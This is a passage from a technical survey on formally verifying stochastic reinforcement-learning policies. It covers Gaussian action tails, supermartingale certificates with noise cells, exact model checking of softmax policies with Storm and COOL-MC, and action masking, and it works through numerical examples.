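The analysis is then almost the same as one based on the actuator limits alone. The walker still walks, presumably because its limbs move little in four milliseconds and independent draws largely cancel. As in the running example, a worst-case set cannot account for that cancellation.

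### Tail events in 80 dimensions

A further difficulty is that every muscle gets its own draw. The software for the tanh walker limits each latent action to between −10 and 10. In the version trained with latent entropy, 3.9% of components exceeded this limit, but at least one component did so on 95.9% of steps. Independent draws would give almost exactly this figure:

1 − (1 − 0.039)^80 = 0.959

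These particular tail events are harmless because tanh is so flat at 10 that the limit changes an executed action by at most 2.1 × 10^-9. An analyst could enclose the actions produced by all values beyond 10 in an interval of that width, without adding any tail probability to the failure bound.

With a four-sigma cut-off, a single muscle's draw falls outside the cut-off with probability 0.000063. With 80 muscles, at least one draw falls outside on 0.5% of steps and in 99.4% of full 1,000-step episodes. The union bound on the probability of such a draw during an episode is 5.1, which exceeds 1, so k = 4 gives no guarantee over an episode. Keeping the bound to 0.01 requires a cut-off of about 5.3 sigma. At that cut-off, the truncated action distribution covers 99% of a typical muscle's range for the executed-entropy walker and 96% for the walker trained without a bonus.

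Averages can also be misleading about how often actions exceed the limit of 10. In the latent-entropy version, this limit lies 3.2 standard deviations from a mean of average size, so a typical muscle would exceed it in only 0.06% of draws. The measured rate is more than 60 times higher, so muscles with unusually large sigmas or extreme means must account for most of it. A real analysis would need each muscle's sigma and bounds on each mean.

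### Verifying the mean action instead

Many researchers avoid these problems by verifying the policy without its noise. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) checked 780 policies for a small wheeled robot that chooses between driving forward, turning left and turning right. They trained the policies with three algorithms, including PPO, and treated them all as deterministic.

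Albool and Shoukry (2026), in *BernBRS*, did the same for continuous actions. They trained a running robot, HalfCheetah, with PPO and verified the network that outputs the mean action. Using a linear approximation of the robot's dynamics, their method computes which starting states lead to a chosen set of final states up to 20 steps later. They include the simulator's clipping as an extra network layer. However, their proof that the combined network is exact requires every action to stay within the limits. The clipped walker would violate that condition almost everywhere, since 82.12% of its means lie outside the limits.

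A result about the mean action transfers to the random policy only if the two behave alike, and He and colleagues' returns show that they may not:

| Task | Entropy bonus | Return with noise | Return without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MyoLeg | latent | 13,829 | 899 |
| MyoLeg | none | 16,011 | 9,154 |
| MyoLeg | executed | 15,539 | 5,001 |
| Dog-Stand | latent | 471 | 496 |
| Dog-Stand | none | 464 | 470 |
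| Dog-Stand | executed | 594 | 643 |

A perfect MyoLeg episode earns 17,000. All three walkers do much worse without noise, although two of them have a sigma of only about 0.5. In Dog-Stand, removing the noise slightly raises the average return.

Part of the reason may be that the mean action is not the average executed action. With a latent mean of 2.14 and a sigma of 2.42, tanh turns the mean into a constant muscle command of 0.99, whereas the average command with noise is about 0.8. Removing the noise therefore makes such a muscle pull harder. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same calculation for the executed-entropy walker gives 0.81 without noise and 0.76 with it, yet its return still falls by two thirds. He et al. also point out that Dog-Stand policies with many actions near the limits lose nothing when the noise is removed.

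Removing a policy's randomness can make it look better or worse than it is. In the running example and in Crazy Climber, the policy is safer without its randomness. In MyoLeg, the policy walks better with noise, so an analyst who studied only the mean action might reject a policy that works.

### Can a bound on the difference justify the shortcut?

Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, study the effect of switching off the noise after training. For a policy with d action dimensions and independent, mean-zero noise at each step, they bound the change in expected cost:

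|cost without noise − cost with noise| ≤ L σ √d

Here L describes how strongly the expected cost responds to changes in the actions, and it can grow with the horizon. The factor σ√d is 21.6 for the latent-entropy walker and 1.7 for the Dog-Stand policy trained without a bonus. This fits the large difference in MyoLeg and the small one in Dog-Stand, but computing the bound requires establishing L for each system.

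The bound also assumes that a small change in the actions causes only a small change in expected cost, which may not hold when the cost measures safety. If the cost is 1 for a failed run and 0 otherwise, and the dynamics are deterministic, a tiny change in the actions can turn a successful run into a failed one and raise the cost from 0 to 1, so no finite L exists.

An analyst can replace this cost with a smooth one that is never smaller. In the running example, the noise-free state never leaves the interval from −0.2 to 0.2. Let the cost rise linearly from 0, when the largest |x| in the run is 0.2, to 1, when it reaches the failure line. The expected cost is then an upper bound on the failure probability. A unit change in one action changes this cost by at most 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, so over 50 steps with sigma 0.5 the bound is

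0.125 × 50 × 0.5 = 3.1

This exceeds 1, so it gives no information about safety. Montenegro and colleagues designed the theorem for training a controller with noise and then deploying it without noise, and it is more useful for that purpose.

### When the mean action is the right thing to verify

If the deployed controller executes the mean action, it is correct to verify that action, and the analysis doesn't need to account for the distribution's tails. This is common. *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance* (2024) tests spacecraft-inspection controllers that always execute the mean, although their networks output both a mean and a variance for each control. *Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (2025) uses a random policy to explore during training and the means at test time.

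Stable-Baselines3's *Reinforcement Learning Tips and Tricks* recommends trying deterministic actions when evaluating PPO policies, because this "frequently leads to better performance". He et al. trained their walkers with the same library, and following that advice by using the mean action would have reduced the return by between 43% and 93%. A developer who switches to the mean action to simplify verification therefore needs to test the controller again.

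The analyst also has to check which actions the software executes. Stable-Baselines3 offers exploration noise that depends on the state and is redrawn from time to time. According to its documentation, the standard prediction function doesn't redraw this noise, so the policy acts deterministically even when the user asks for random actions. The executed action can still include the last noise drawn, so it may differ from the mean action.

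### Bounded actions under sensor error: the VIA study

Imperfect sensors can also produce a set of possible actions, even when the policy has no randomness. He, Huang and colleagues (2026) analyse this case in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*. Their method, VIA, trains a wheeled robot to reach a goal among obstacles while limiting the cost of its worst runs. After training, a tool called POLAR computes a set containing every action the network could output if each sensor reading were wrong by up to 0.01.

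The study compared VIA with six other training methods. Two of them, SAC-Lagrangian and WCSAC, were originally built on SAC, which trains stochastic policies. To compare the methods on equal terms, the study switched both to TD3, which trains deterministic policies, so its results don't show how safe the original stochastic policies would be.

The safety check has three steps:

1. At each state on a recorded run, POLAR computes an interval for the robot's forward speed and another for its turning speed.
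2. The check takes the two endpoints and the midpoint of each interval, which gives nine combinations.
3. It simulates each combination for one control interval and counts the state as safe if none of them causes a collision.

Only the first step is a proof. The nine combinations do not include every action in the intervals, and the check does not cover unvisited states or what happens after the next action. He, Huang and colleagues state that it is "not a formal proof of closed-loop safety".

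The share of states that pass is also a poor guide to the probability of a collision during a run:

| Method | Runs that ended in a collision | States that passed the check |
|---|---|---|
| VIA | 1.7% | 99.1% |
| TD3 without safety constraints | 15.0% | 98.4% |
| RCPO | 4.0% | 97.4% |
| SAC-Lagrangian, moved to TD3 | 36.0% | 94.3% |

VIA was best on both measures. But plain TD3 passed the check more often than RCPO, a method that penalises unsafe behaviour during training, even though TD3 collided almost four times as often. When the researchers moved VIA to a physical robot, the collision rate rose from 1.7% to 8.0% while the share of safe states stayed at about 99%. A run passes through many states and one bad state is enough to make it fail, so collisions can be frequent even when nearly all states are safe.

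Extending the check to a random policy would also require much wider intervals. In simulation, sensor error made the interval for VIA's forward speed 0.019 metres per second wide on average. Gaussian noise with a sigma of only 0.01 metres per second, cut off at four sigma, would add 0.08 to that width, and the analyst would still have to account for the probability of noise beyond the cut-off.

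## Dividing the noise into cells instead of discarding its tails

For the 80-muscle walker, any cut-off wide enough to keep most draws also left the adversary almost the whole actuator range. Much of the lost precision comes from treating every draw inside the cut-off alike, although a draw near zero is far more likely than one near the edge. An analyst can keep this information by dividing the noise range into cells, recording each cell's probability, and assuming the worst case only within each cell. Researchers use such cells to check supermartingale certificates, which are functions of the state whose expected value must not rise from one step to the next.

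### The certificate and the bound it gives

Let V be a function of the state that is never negative and is at least 1 at every unsafe state. Suppose that from every safe state x,

E[V(next state)] ≤ V(x)

Abate, Edwards and colleagues (2026) prove in *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* that the failure probability from a starting state x(0) is then at most V(x(0)), however long the run. This is because, if each run is frozen at its first failure, the expected value of V never rises and so stays at or below V(x(0)). V is at least 1 on failed runs and at least 0 on the others, so its expected value is at least the probability of failure.

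The reach-avoid supermartingale of Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-Avoid Guarantees*, also proves a lower bound on the probability of reaching a target set. Its value must be at most 1 at initial states, be at least 1/(1 − p) at unsafe states, and fall in expectation by at least some fixed ε > 0 at each step until the system reaches the target. With probability at least p, the system then reaches the target without first entering an unsafe state.

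The running example eventually fails with probability 1, so no certificate can give it a useful bound over an infinite horizon. With V(x) = x² and no actuator limits, the expected next value is 0.64x² + 0.0025, which exceeds x² when |x| is below 0.083. Over a finite horizon of T steps, V can rise by up to c per step in expectation. The quantity V(x(t)) + c(T − t) then never rises in expectation, so the same argument bounds the failure probability by V(x(0)) + cT.

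The result depends heavily on the choice of V. These bounds are for the running example without actuator limits, over 50 steps from |x| ≤ 0.2, with exact expected values:

| V(x) | Largest starting value | Largest expected rise per step | Failure bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 0.04 | 0.0025 | 0.165 |
| x⁴ | 0.0016 | 0.000058 | 0.0045 |
| x⁶ | 0.000064 | 0.0000042 | 0.00027 |
| cosh(80x)/cosh(80) | 2 × 10^-28 | 3 × 10^-19 | 2 × 10^-17 |

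Truncation gave a bound of 0.0032 for the same system, and the tube gave about 10^-28. The last function gives a looser bound than the tube because the bound includes the largest rise in the function's expected value at all 50 steps, even though that rise occurs near |x| = 0.49, where the system almost never is.

### One step of the running example

When V is a neural network, its expected value has no simple formula. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, bound it by dividing the noise space into cells C₁, …, C_n:

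E[V(next state)] ≤ Σ P(w in C_i) · (largest V(next state) for w in C_i)

The right-hand side replaces V by its largest value on each cell, so it can only be too high. Interval arithmetic bounds that largest value by passing the whole cell through the network layer by layer.

Take the running example with clipping to the range from −1 to 1, and let V(x) = x². At x = 0.5 the latent action is −1 + 0.5w and V is 0.25. With cell edges at −3, −1, 1 and 3 standard deviations, the calculation is:

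| Cell of w | Probability | Executed action | Next state | Largest V | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below −3 | 0.00135 | −1 | 0.40 | 0.1600 | 0.0002 |
| −3 to −1 | 0.1573 | −1 | 0.40 | 0.1600 | 0.0252 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.6827 | −1 to −0.5 | 0.40 to 0.45 | 0.2025 | 0.1382 |
| 1 to 3 | 0.1573 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.3025 | 0.0476 |
| above 3 | 0.00135 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.55 to 0.60 | 0.3600 | 0.0005 |

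The contributions add up to 0.212, which is below 0.25, so V falls in expectation at x = 0.5. The exact expected value is 0.177. With tanh instead of clipping, the same cells give 0.215.

Narrower cells reduce the gap, and placing edges at every half standard deviation from −3 to 3 makes 14 cells and lowers the bound to 0.183. The extra precision matters most near zero, where the true decrease is small. The exact expected value of x² falls whenever |x| is above about 0.08, but with the five cells in the table, this can be proved only when |x| is above about 0.28.

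### Mapping unbounded noise to the unit interval

Ansaripour, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, split bounded noise into finitely many cells directly. For unbounded noise with independent components, they first apply the probability integral transform to each component. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal draw w, then

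u = Φ(w)

is uniform between 0 and 1. The analyst divides the unit interval into cells and recovers the draw as w = Φ⁻¹(u). The length of a cell in u is its probability. The edges at −3, −1, 1 and 3 become 0.00135, 0.159, 0.841 and 0.99865.

The paper's printed formula multiplies each cell's worst value by the volume of the largest cell instead of by the cell's own probability. After the transform, this is still a valid upper bound when V is non-negative, but it is very loose if the cells differ in size. For the five cells above it gives 0.81, which is too high to prove anything, while five cells of equal probability give 0.209. For bounded noise, where the paper skips the transform, the formula is safe only if the noise density never exceeds 1. This holds in the paper's experiments, where the density peaks at exactly 1.

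### The outermost cells still stand for infinite ranges

The transform gives a bounded space to divide into cells, but the noise itself is still unbounded. The cell from 0.99865 to 1 is short, but it contains every draw above 3 standard deviations. Computing the bound therefore requires the largest value of V over an unbounded range of draws.

In the clipped example this value is 0.36, because no draw can move the state beyond 0.6. Without clipping or squashing, the next state is 0.4 + 0.05w, and its square has no upper limit. The last cell contributes 0.00135 times infinity, so the bound is infinite, although the exact expected value is 0.1625. Adding more cells doesn't help, because at least one of them always extends to infinity.

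Alternatively, the analyst can bound V by replacing x² with the smaller of x² and 1, since the proof does not require V to exceed 1. Each outermost cell then contributes at most its own probability. For the unclipped example at x = 0.5, the five cells give 0.208, which again proves a decrease.

Capping V in this way counts a draw in an outermost cell as a failure, just as truncation does, but the outer edges can lie well beyond truncation's limit of about k = 4. Moving them to 5 adds some cells with very little probability. For V = x⁶, the outermost cells then add 0.00000057 per step, or 0.00003 over 50 steps, to a bound that approaches 0.00027 as the inner cells become narrow. The effect of a draw of 4.5 on V is now weighted by the draw's small probability, so an adversary can no longer choose it freely at every step.

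Ansaripour and colleagues get bounded values by assuming a compact state space and a maximum step size that holds for every draw. Gaussian noise added directly to the state has no maximum step size, but a Gaussian policy can have one if the actuator clips or squashes its actions. In the running example, the maximum is 0.1.

### From one state to every state

A certificate has to satisfy its condition at every state, and the calculation above covers only x = 0.5. Ansaripour and colleagues check a grid of states and use Lipschitz constants to cover the gaps. If every state is within τ of a grid point, they require at each grid point x that

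E[V(next state)] < V(x) − τK, where K = L_V · (L_f · (L_π + 1) + 1)

Here L_V, L_f and L_π are Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the dynamics and the policy. In the clipped example they are 2.2, 1 and 2, so K is 8.8, and the margin of 0.038 at x = 0.5 covers only the states within about 0.0043. As with the tube, multiplying separate constants ignores the fact that the policy moves the state towards zero. Two states that receive the same draw never move further apart in one closed-loop step, so K = 4.4 would be enough and the grid could be half as dense.

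High confidence requires a much finer grid, because V must rise from 1 at the start to 1/(1 − p) at the failure line. To certify a failure probability of 0.0032 in the running example, V must rise to 312.5 over a distance of 0.8, which requires a slope of at least 389. Badings and colleagues instead train the network to represent the logarithm of the certificate, which reduces the required slope to 7.2. With V now denoting this logarithm, the check has to bound the logarithm of the expected value of exp(V), but the cells work in the same way. In their own example, with p = 0.9999, the grid can be more than 60 times coarser in each dimension.

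### Cells as a finite branching model

The cells can also describe the policy without any certificate. At each step, a cell is sampled with its known probability, and an adversary then chooses any noise value within that cell. The adversary could choose values exactly as the true policy does, so the true policy's failure probability is at most the highest the adversary can achieve.

From x = 0.5, the clipped example branches as follows:

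- with probability 0.1587, to exactly 0.40,
- with probability 0.6827, to somewhere between 0.40 and 0.45,
- with probability 0.1573, to somewhere between 0.45 and 0.55,
- with probability 0.00135, to somewhere between 0.55 and 0.60.

The two lowest cells have merged because clipping maps both to −1. The cell probabilities, like the tail mass, stay the same even if sigma varies with the state.

Plain truncation uses two cells, |w| ≤ k and |w| > k, and treats the second as a failure. Counting tail events for bounded actions uses the same two cells, but keeps analysing runs that enter the second and merges all runs with the same number of tail events. Some merging is unavoidable, because five cells over 50 steps make about 9 × 10^34 sequences. A certificate merges them by summarising everything that can happen after a state in one number. Another option is to group the states into finitely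 many regions, which leads to the interval models used below for softmax policies.

### The cost in many dimensions

If a policy has m action dimensions and the analyst divides each into c cells, there are c^m combinations to check at every grid point. Five cells per dimension give 625 combinations for 4 actuators, about 10 million for 10 actuators, and about 8 × 10^55 for the 80-muscle walker. Even two cells per muscle give the walker about 10^24 combinations.

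The computation needed for the grid of states also grows exponentially with the number of state variables, which Ansaripour and colleagues name as a limitation. Their method's computation grows only linearly with the size of the policy network, so a large network is less of an obstacle than a system with many state variables.

If the action is not clipped or squashed and the next state is an affine function of it, the combined effect of all the actuators on the state is Gaussian. The analyst can then divide this combined effect into cells instead of dividing the individual draws. For example, eighty actuators that push a single state variable need cells in only one dimension. Clipping the action makes the outermost cells finite, but it also makes the combined effect non-Gaussian, so this simplification no longer applies.

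### What researchers have tested

The experiments with noise cells all verify deterministic policies, and the noise comes from the plant (the system that the policy controls). Ansaripour and colleagues use Gaussian action noise, with a standard deviation that falls from 0.5 to 0.05, but only while pre-training the policy with PPO.

The mathematics doesn't depend on this distinction. An analyst can treat the network as a deterministic policy that outputs a mean and a sigma, and move the draw of w and the clipping into the plant. The methods could then apply to a Gaussian policy if the redefined plant meets their assumptions, but these experiments don't show how well they would work. The experiments also used little plant noise. In the two-dimensional linear system of Ansaripour and colleagues, the noise moves each state variable by at most 0.002 per step, in a state space 1.4 wide. Because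 that noise follows a triangular distribution between fixed limits, the experiments didn't need the probability integral transform.

That study trained the policy and the certificate together and proved that the system eventually stays in a chosen region with probability 1. The linear system took 3,660 seconds and an inverted pendulum 2,619 seconds. Both have only two state variables, but the reported grid resolution requires about 2,000 points per variable, or 4 million in total. A guarantee of eventual stability can still allow the system to leave the region many times before it stays. For the pendulum, the certificate showed that once the system reaches a smaller set inside the region, it has at most a 97% chance of leaving the region again. That is enough for the proof, because any bound below 100% rules out endless departures.

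Žikelić and colleagues tested reach-avoid certificates on similar versions of these two systems and on a collision-avoidance task, with a time limit of three hours. The table gives the highest probability they could certify:

| Task | 100 rounds of PPO, then joint training | 20 rounds of PPO, policy fixed | 20 rounds of PPO, then joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 93.3% | failed | 96.7% |
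| Inverted pendulum | 92.1% | failed | failed |
| Collision avoidance | 90.4% | failed | 80.9% |

The middle column is the closest to certifying a policy that someone else has trained, and none of its attempts succeeded. These policies had little training and may have been unsafe, so the failures don't show that the method would reject a good policy. But when a search fails, we can't tell whether the policy or the certificate was at fault. Badings and colleagues later certified probabilities as high as 99.9999%, again while letting the policy change during the search.

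Abate, Edwards and colleagues compute the expected value symbolically, without cells, and use an automated solver to search for any state that violates the conditions. They also rewrite all noise as uniform draws, and their definitions allow the noise distribution to depend on the state, as it does in a Gaussian policy. The programs they show use only yes-or-no draws, for which the expected value is a short sum.

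In one of their programs, a robot starts at position 10 and moves down by 2 or up by 1 with equal probability, until it drops below 0 or passes 100. Their learned certificate, with three neurons, bounds the probability of passing 100 at 0.027, compared with 0.099 for the best linear certificate. The function φ^(x − 101), where φ is the golden ratio (about 1.618), also meets the conditions because its expected value stays constant, and it gives a bound of about 10^-19. As in the running example, an exponentially growing function bounds the probability of rare failures far more tightly than a slowly growing one, and a small network of linear pieces cannot match it.

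More recent work extends the certificates in other directions. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, define them for stochastic policies, so the expected value is also taken over the policy's random actions. They prove that, with a suitable reward, the value function estimated by reinforcement learning can be turned into a certificate for a policy that meets its specification with probability 1. The theory covers continuous states and actions, but the experiments use a finite grid world, where the expected values are finite sums. Mallik and Žikelić (2026), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, handle systems with unknown parameters, but only deterministic policies. Their running example has uniform noise in the plant. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) tests the expected-decrease condition on observed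 runs, which gives statistical evidence about a certificate while the system operates.

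## Exact branching over softmax actions in finite systems

A softmax policy chooses among finitely many actions, and the network gives the probability of each. The analysis therefore does not need to truncate the distribution or divide it into cells. If the system also has finitely many states, an analyst can compute the exact failure probability rather than an upper bound.

### Building the Markov chain

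Gross and Spieker published an early version of this method in 2024. It works as follows:

1. Start from the initial state and ask the network for its action probabilities there.
2. For every action with positive probability, add every state that the action can lead to.
3. Repeat this for each new state until no more appear.
4. For each pair of states s and s′, add up the ways of moving from one to the other:

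P(s, s′) = Σ π(a | s) · Tr(s, a, s′)

The sum runs over the actions a, where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks a in state s and Tr(s, a, s′) is the probability that the system then moves to s′. The result is the induced Markov chain, which has a finite set of states, a fixed probability for every move, and no actions left to choose.

In Gross and Spieker's small example, the policy picks UP in state A with probability 0.3, and UP leads from A to B with probability 0.2, so the chain moves from A to B with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The policy picks DOWN with probability 0.7, so the third action has probability zero and the method ignores it. A softmax policy would give that action a nonzero probability.

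The last step passes the chain to Storm, a model checker described in the tutorial *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026). Storm computes the probability on the whole chain instead of estimating it from sampled runs, so the only error is a small numerical one (Gross, 2026, *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*).

The method only queries the network, so the number of layers and neurons doesn't limit it. But it needs a model of the environment with discrete states and actions, and a policy that chooses actions based only on the current state.

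### The running example with three actions

Suppose the policy chooses among the actions −1, 0 and 1, and the state still moves by a tenth of the action. Let the logits be 3x for −1, 0 for 0 and −3x for 1. Near zero, the average action is then about −2x, as in the Gaussian version. The action probabilities are:

| State x | Action −1 | Action 0 | Action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
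| 0.2 | 0.541 | 0.297 | 0.163 |
| 0.5 | 0.786 | 0.175 | 0.039 |
| 0.9 | 0.933 | 0.063 | 0.004 |

From x = 0.2, the tree of possible action sequences again has 3^50 paths. But the state depends only on the number of right and left moves, not their order. The policy and the dynamics depend only on the current state, so all paths that arrive at 0.3 have the same future and the analysis can merge them. This leaves 19 safe states, from −0.9 to 0.9, and one failure state.

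Let F_n(x) be the probability of failing within n steps from x. F_0 is 0 at every safe state, F_n is always 1 at the failure state, and for safe x

F_(n+1)(x) = Σ π(a | x) · F_n(x + 0.1a)

Each round takes 57 multiplications, three for each safe state, so 50 rounds take 2,850. The failure probability from 0.2 is about 1.7 × 10^-11.

The system would fail at step 8 if an adversary chose the actions, but would never go beyond 0.2 if the policy always took its highest-scoring action. When actions are sampled from the policy, the system can reach the same states as under the adversary but almost never reaches the outer ones. Over an infinite horizon, it still fails with probability 1, after about 3 × 10^12 steps on average.

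States can be merged only if they are exactly equal. In double-precision arithmetic, 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.1 gives 0.20000000000000004, so a program that stored x as a floating-point number would treat a return to 0.2 as a new state. Storing the number of tenths as an integer avoids this, and Gross and Spieker's method requires integer state features.

### Benchmark results

Gross and Spieker trained policies with PPO for three games. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road. In Avoidance, an agent shares a grid with two moving obstacles. The third game is Crazy Climber. They compared the sampled policy with a greedy version that always takes the most probable action, and with the model of the game alone, where the checker finds the highest probability that any choice of actions could achieve:

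| Property | Actions | States | Probability | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: reach the other side | greedy | 123 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| | sampled | 496 | 0.7 | 11 |
| | no policy | 496 | 1.0 | 0.06 |
| Crazy Climber: ever collide | greedy | 8,192 | 0.0 | 146 |
| | sampled | 40,960 | 1.0 | 1,313 |
| | no policy | 40,960 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Avoidance: collide in under 100 steps | greedy | 625 | 0.84 | 1.5 |
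| | sampled | 15,625 | 0.84 | 1,325 |
| | no policy | 15,625 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

In all three games, the sampled policy reaches the same number of states as the model with no policy, because softmax gives every action a nonzero probability. In Gross and Spieker's figures, only the greedy policy reduces the number of states, although they write that both policies do. The sampled chain has fewer transitions than the model with no policy (892,165 against 1,529,185 in Avoidance), presumably because it combines different actions that lead to the same next state.

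The collision probability of 1.0 in Crazy Climber has no time limit, so it says little about the quality of the policy.

In Avoidance, which has a time limit, the greedy and sampled policies both collide with probability 0.84. The sampled policy's 15,625 states (25³) fit three objects moving on a five-by-five grid, while the greedy policy's 625 (25²) fit two moving obstacles and an agent that stays in one cell. If the greedy agent does stay in one cell, the policy may have learned little about avoiding obstacles, which would explain why sampling from it makes little difference.

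Almost all the time goes into building the chain rather than checking it. The model without a policy needs no network queries, and for Avoidance it was built more than 600 times faster.

### Later work mostly checks greedy policies

*Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross, 2025) is the closest successor. It applies the same formula to policies that run on simulated quantum circuits, whose measurements are random. In Freeway, the quantum policy and a conventional one both produced chains with 496 states and 2,080 transitions, but the quantum policy reached the goal with probability 0.621 and the conventional one with probability 0.7. Gross gives the same explanation for the equal sizes, that both policies assign every action a non-zero probability. Hardware noise also enters the analysis through the action probabilities, which it changes before the chain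 is built.

Most other recent studies with COOL-MC, the tool that connects trained policies to Storm, check a deterministic policy. Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, trained a PPO policy to order blood platelets, with 31 possible order sizes. The greedy policy reaches 5,209 states and has a 2.9% probability of running out of stock within 200 steps. A policy that sampled from a softmax over the permitted orders would reach all 1,684,220 states of the full model. Querying the network once per state would take roughly 15 to 40 hours at the speeds Gross and Spieker measured on the same type of processor, although evaluating many states at once should shorten this. A companion study of bridge maintenance, also called *COOL-MC* (2026), checks a deterministic policy that chooses among up to 63 affordable combinations of repairs in each state.

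Language models sample tokens from a softmax distribution, so they can also serve as stochastic policies. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) uses them to select actions in small grid worlds, but with fixed random seeds, which make the selection deterministic. The software used in the paper did not expose the token probabilities needed to analyze the stochastic version exactly.

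### When states do not merge

The running example is small because its moves commute, and a step right followed by a step left returns to the same state. If friction changed the dynamics to x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + 0.1a(t), each step would shrink the effect of earlier actions, and no two different action sequences of the same length would lead to the same state.

To see why, suppose two sequences did. The differences between their actions, c_0, c_1, … counted back from the last step, would satisfy

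c_0 + 0.8c_1 + 0.8²c_2 + … = 0

Writing 0.8 as 4/5 and clearing the denominators shows that c_0 must be divisible by 4. Since c_0 is between −2 and 2, it must be zero, and the same argument applies to c_1 and all the others. After 50 steps the chain would have 3^50 distinct states. This system can't fail, but the same growth also occurs in systems that can fail.

Text generation has the same problem, because the state is all the text written so far. In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) kept at most 15 possible tokens per step and still needed 255,085 states to cover five tokens from one model.

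Starting from a region of states creates a different difficulty. From any single start, the three-action example has at most 20 safe states, spaced 0.1 apart. But starts at 0.2 and 0.1999 lead to different sets of states, and the interval from −0.2 to 0.2 contains infinitely many starts. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) models this case as a process with finitely many branches at each state but possibly uncountably many states. The analysis then has to group states into regions, and within each region an action has a range of probabilities instead of a single value.

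### Dropping unlikely actions

An analyst can make the chain smaller by dropping actions whose probability is below some threshold. The deployed policy can still take the dropped actions, just as it can still sample from the tails of a Gaussian, so their probability has to count as failure. The simplest way to do this is to redirect every dropped action to the failure state.

In the running example, the only actions with a probability below 5% are those that move outwards from states far from zero. Dropping them has these effects over 50 steps from 0.2:

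| Actions dropped | Safe states left | Bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| none | 19 | 1.7 × 10^-11 (exact) |
| below 1% | 17 | 3.8 × 10^-9 |
| below 2.5% | 13 | 3.2 × 10^-5 |
| below 5% | 11 | 0.0012 |

Rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, without counting the dropped ones toward failure, would wrongly give the deployed policy a failure probability of zero in the last three rows.

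Dropping actions adds little to the probability bound because the chain weights each dropped action by the probability of being in a state where the policy might take it. With the 1% threshold, the largest dropped probability is 0.0075. A plain union bound would count it at each of the 50 steps and add 0.37, even though the state is hardly ever at 0.8, where that action is available.

Other tools drop whole states on the same principle. *STAMINA* (Neupane, Myers and colleagues, 2019) stops exploring when the estimated probability of reaching a state falls below a threshold, and redirects the remaining transitions to an absorbing state. The upper bound on the event's probability includes the probability of reaching the absorbing state, and the lower bound excludes it. For a genetic circuit, a threshold of 10^-3 put the probability of a mistaken switch between 0 and 0.70, while 10^-9 narrowed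 it to between 0.0131 and 0.0136.

In *Of Cores*, Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2019) look for a set of states that the system leaves with probability below ε, whatever actions it takes. In their example, cosmic radiation corrupts a plane's computer during a flight with probability 10^-10. Assuming that this always causes a crash barely changes the result and avoids having to model the recovery procedure. If the system can get from every state to every other, an infinite run eventually leaves any smaller set, so they also define a version that covers only the first n steps.

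The redirected probability can be large. In their study of text generation, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb kept the most likely tokens until they had covered 80% of the probability or reached 15 tokens, and sent the remaining probability to a terminal state. If exactly 80% remains at each of five steps, 67% of the probability ends up in the terminal state. For one model, they report a 3.65% probability of text leaning towards male terms. This figure is exact for the restricted process but only a lower bound for the model itself. Counting the terminal state as text leaning towards male terms could give an upper bound of about 70%.

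### Masking actions in the deployed policy

If the deployed policy itself never takes an action, the analysis can omit that action without introducing error. Masking prevents the policy from taking an action by changing its logit before the softmax. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) sets the logit to minus infinity, which makes the action's probability exactly zero. If three actions each have probability 1/3, masking one leaves the other two with probability 1/2 each.

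In the running example, masking action 1 at x = 0.9 and action −1 at x = −0.9 is enough to prevent failure, even over an infinite horizon. The unmasked policy takes these actions only 0.4% of the time in those states. The mask is this simple because the state can stop immediately. A vehicle with momentum may be unable to avoid a crash several steps before it happens, so the mask would have to apply earlier, and finding out how early requires a separate analysis.

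Some implementations mask actions with a large negative logit instead of minus infinity. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) describes the resulting probability as "virtually zero", which is not enough for a proof over an infinite horizon. However, single-precision arithmetic rounds the exponential of anything below about −104 to zero, so a sufficiently negative logit excludes the action. The same rounding can exclude an unmasked action whose logit is more than about 104 below the highest one, but a proof that relied on this would hold only for that software.

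A shield is an alternative to masking that acts after the policy has chosen an action. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) describes a shield that lets safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones with a safe action. For a sampled policy, the replacement would gain all the probability of the action it replaces. With three equally likely actions, replacing the third with the first gives probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, whereas masking the third gives 1/2 and 1/2. The chain must therefore use the probabilities produced by the deployed system's mechanism.

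## Interval Markov decision processes for softmax policies in continuous state spaces

Bacci and Parker use one finite model to cover a whole region of starting states, instead of building an exact chain for each state. They group states into regions and record the lowest and highest probability that the policy assigns to each action within each region. These ranges label the transitions of the resulting model, an interval Markov decision process (IMDP).

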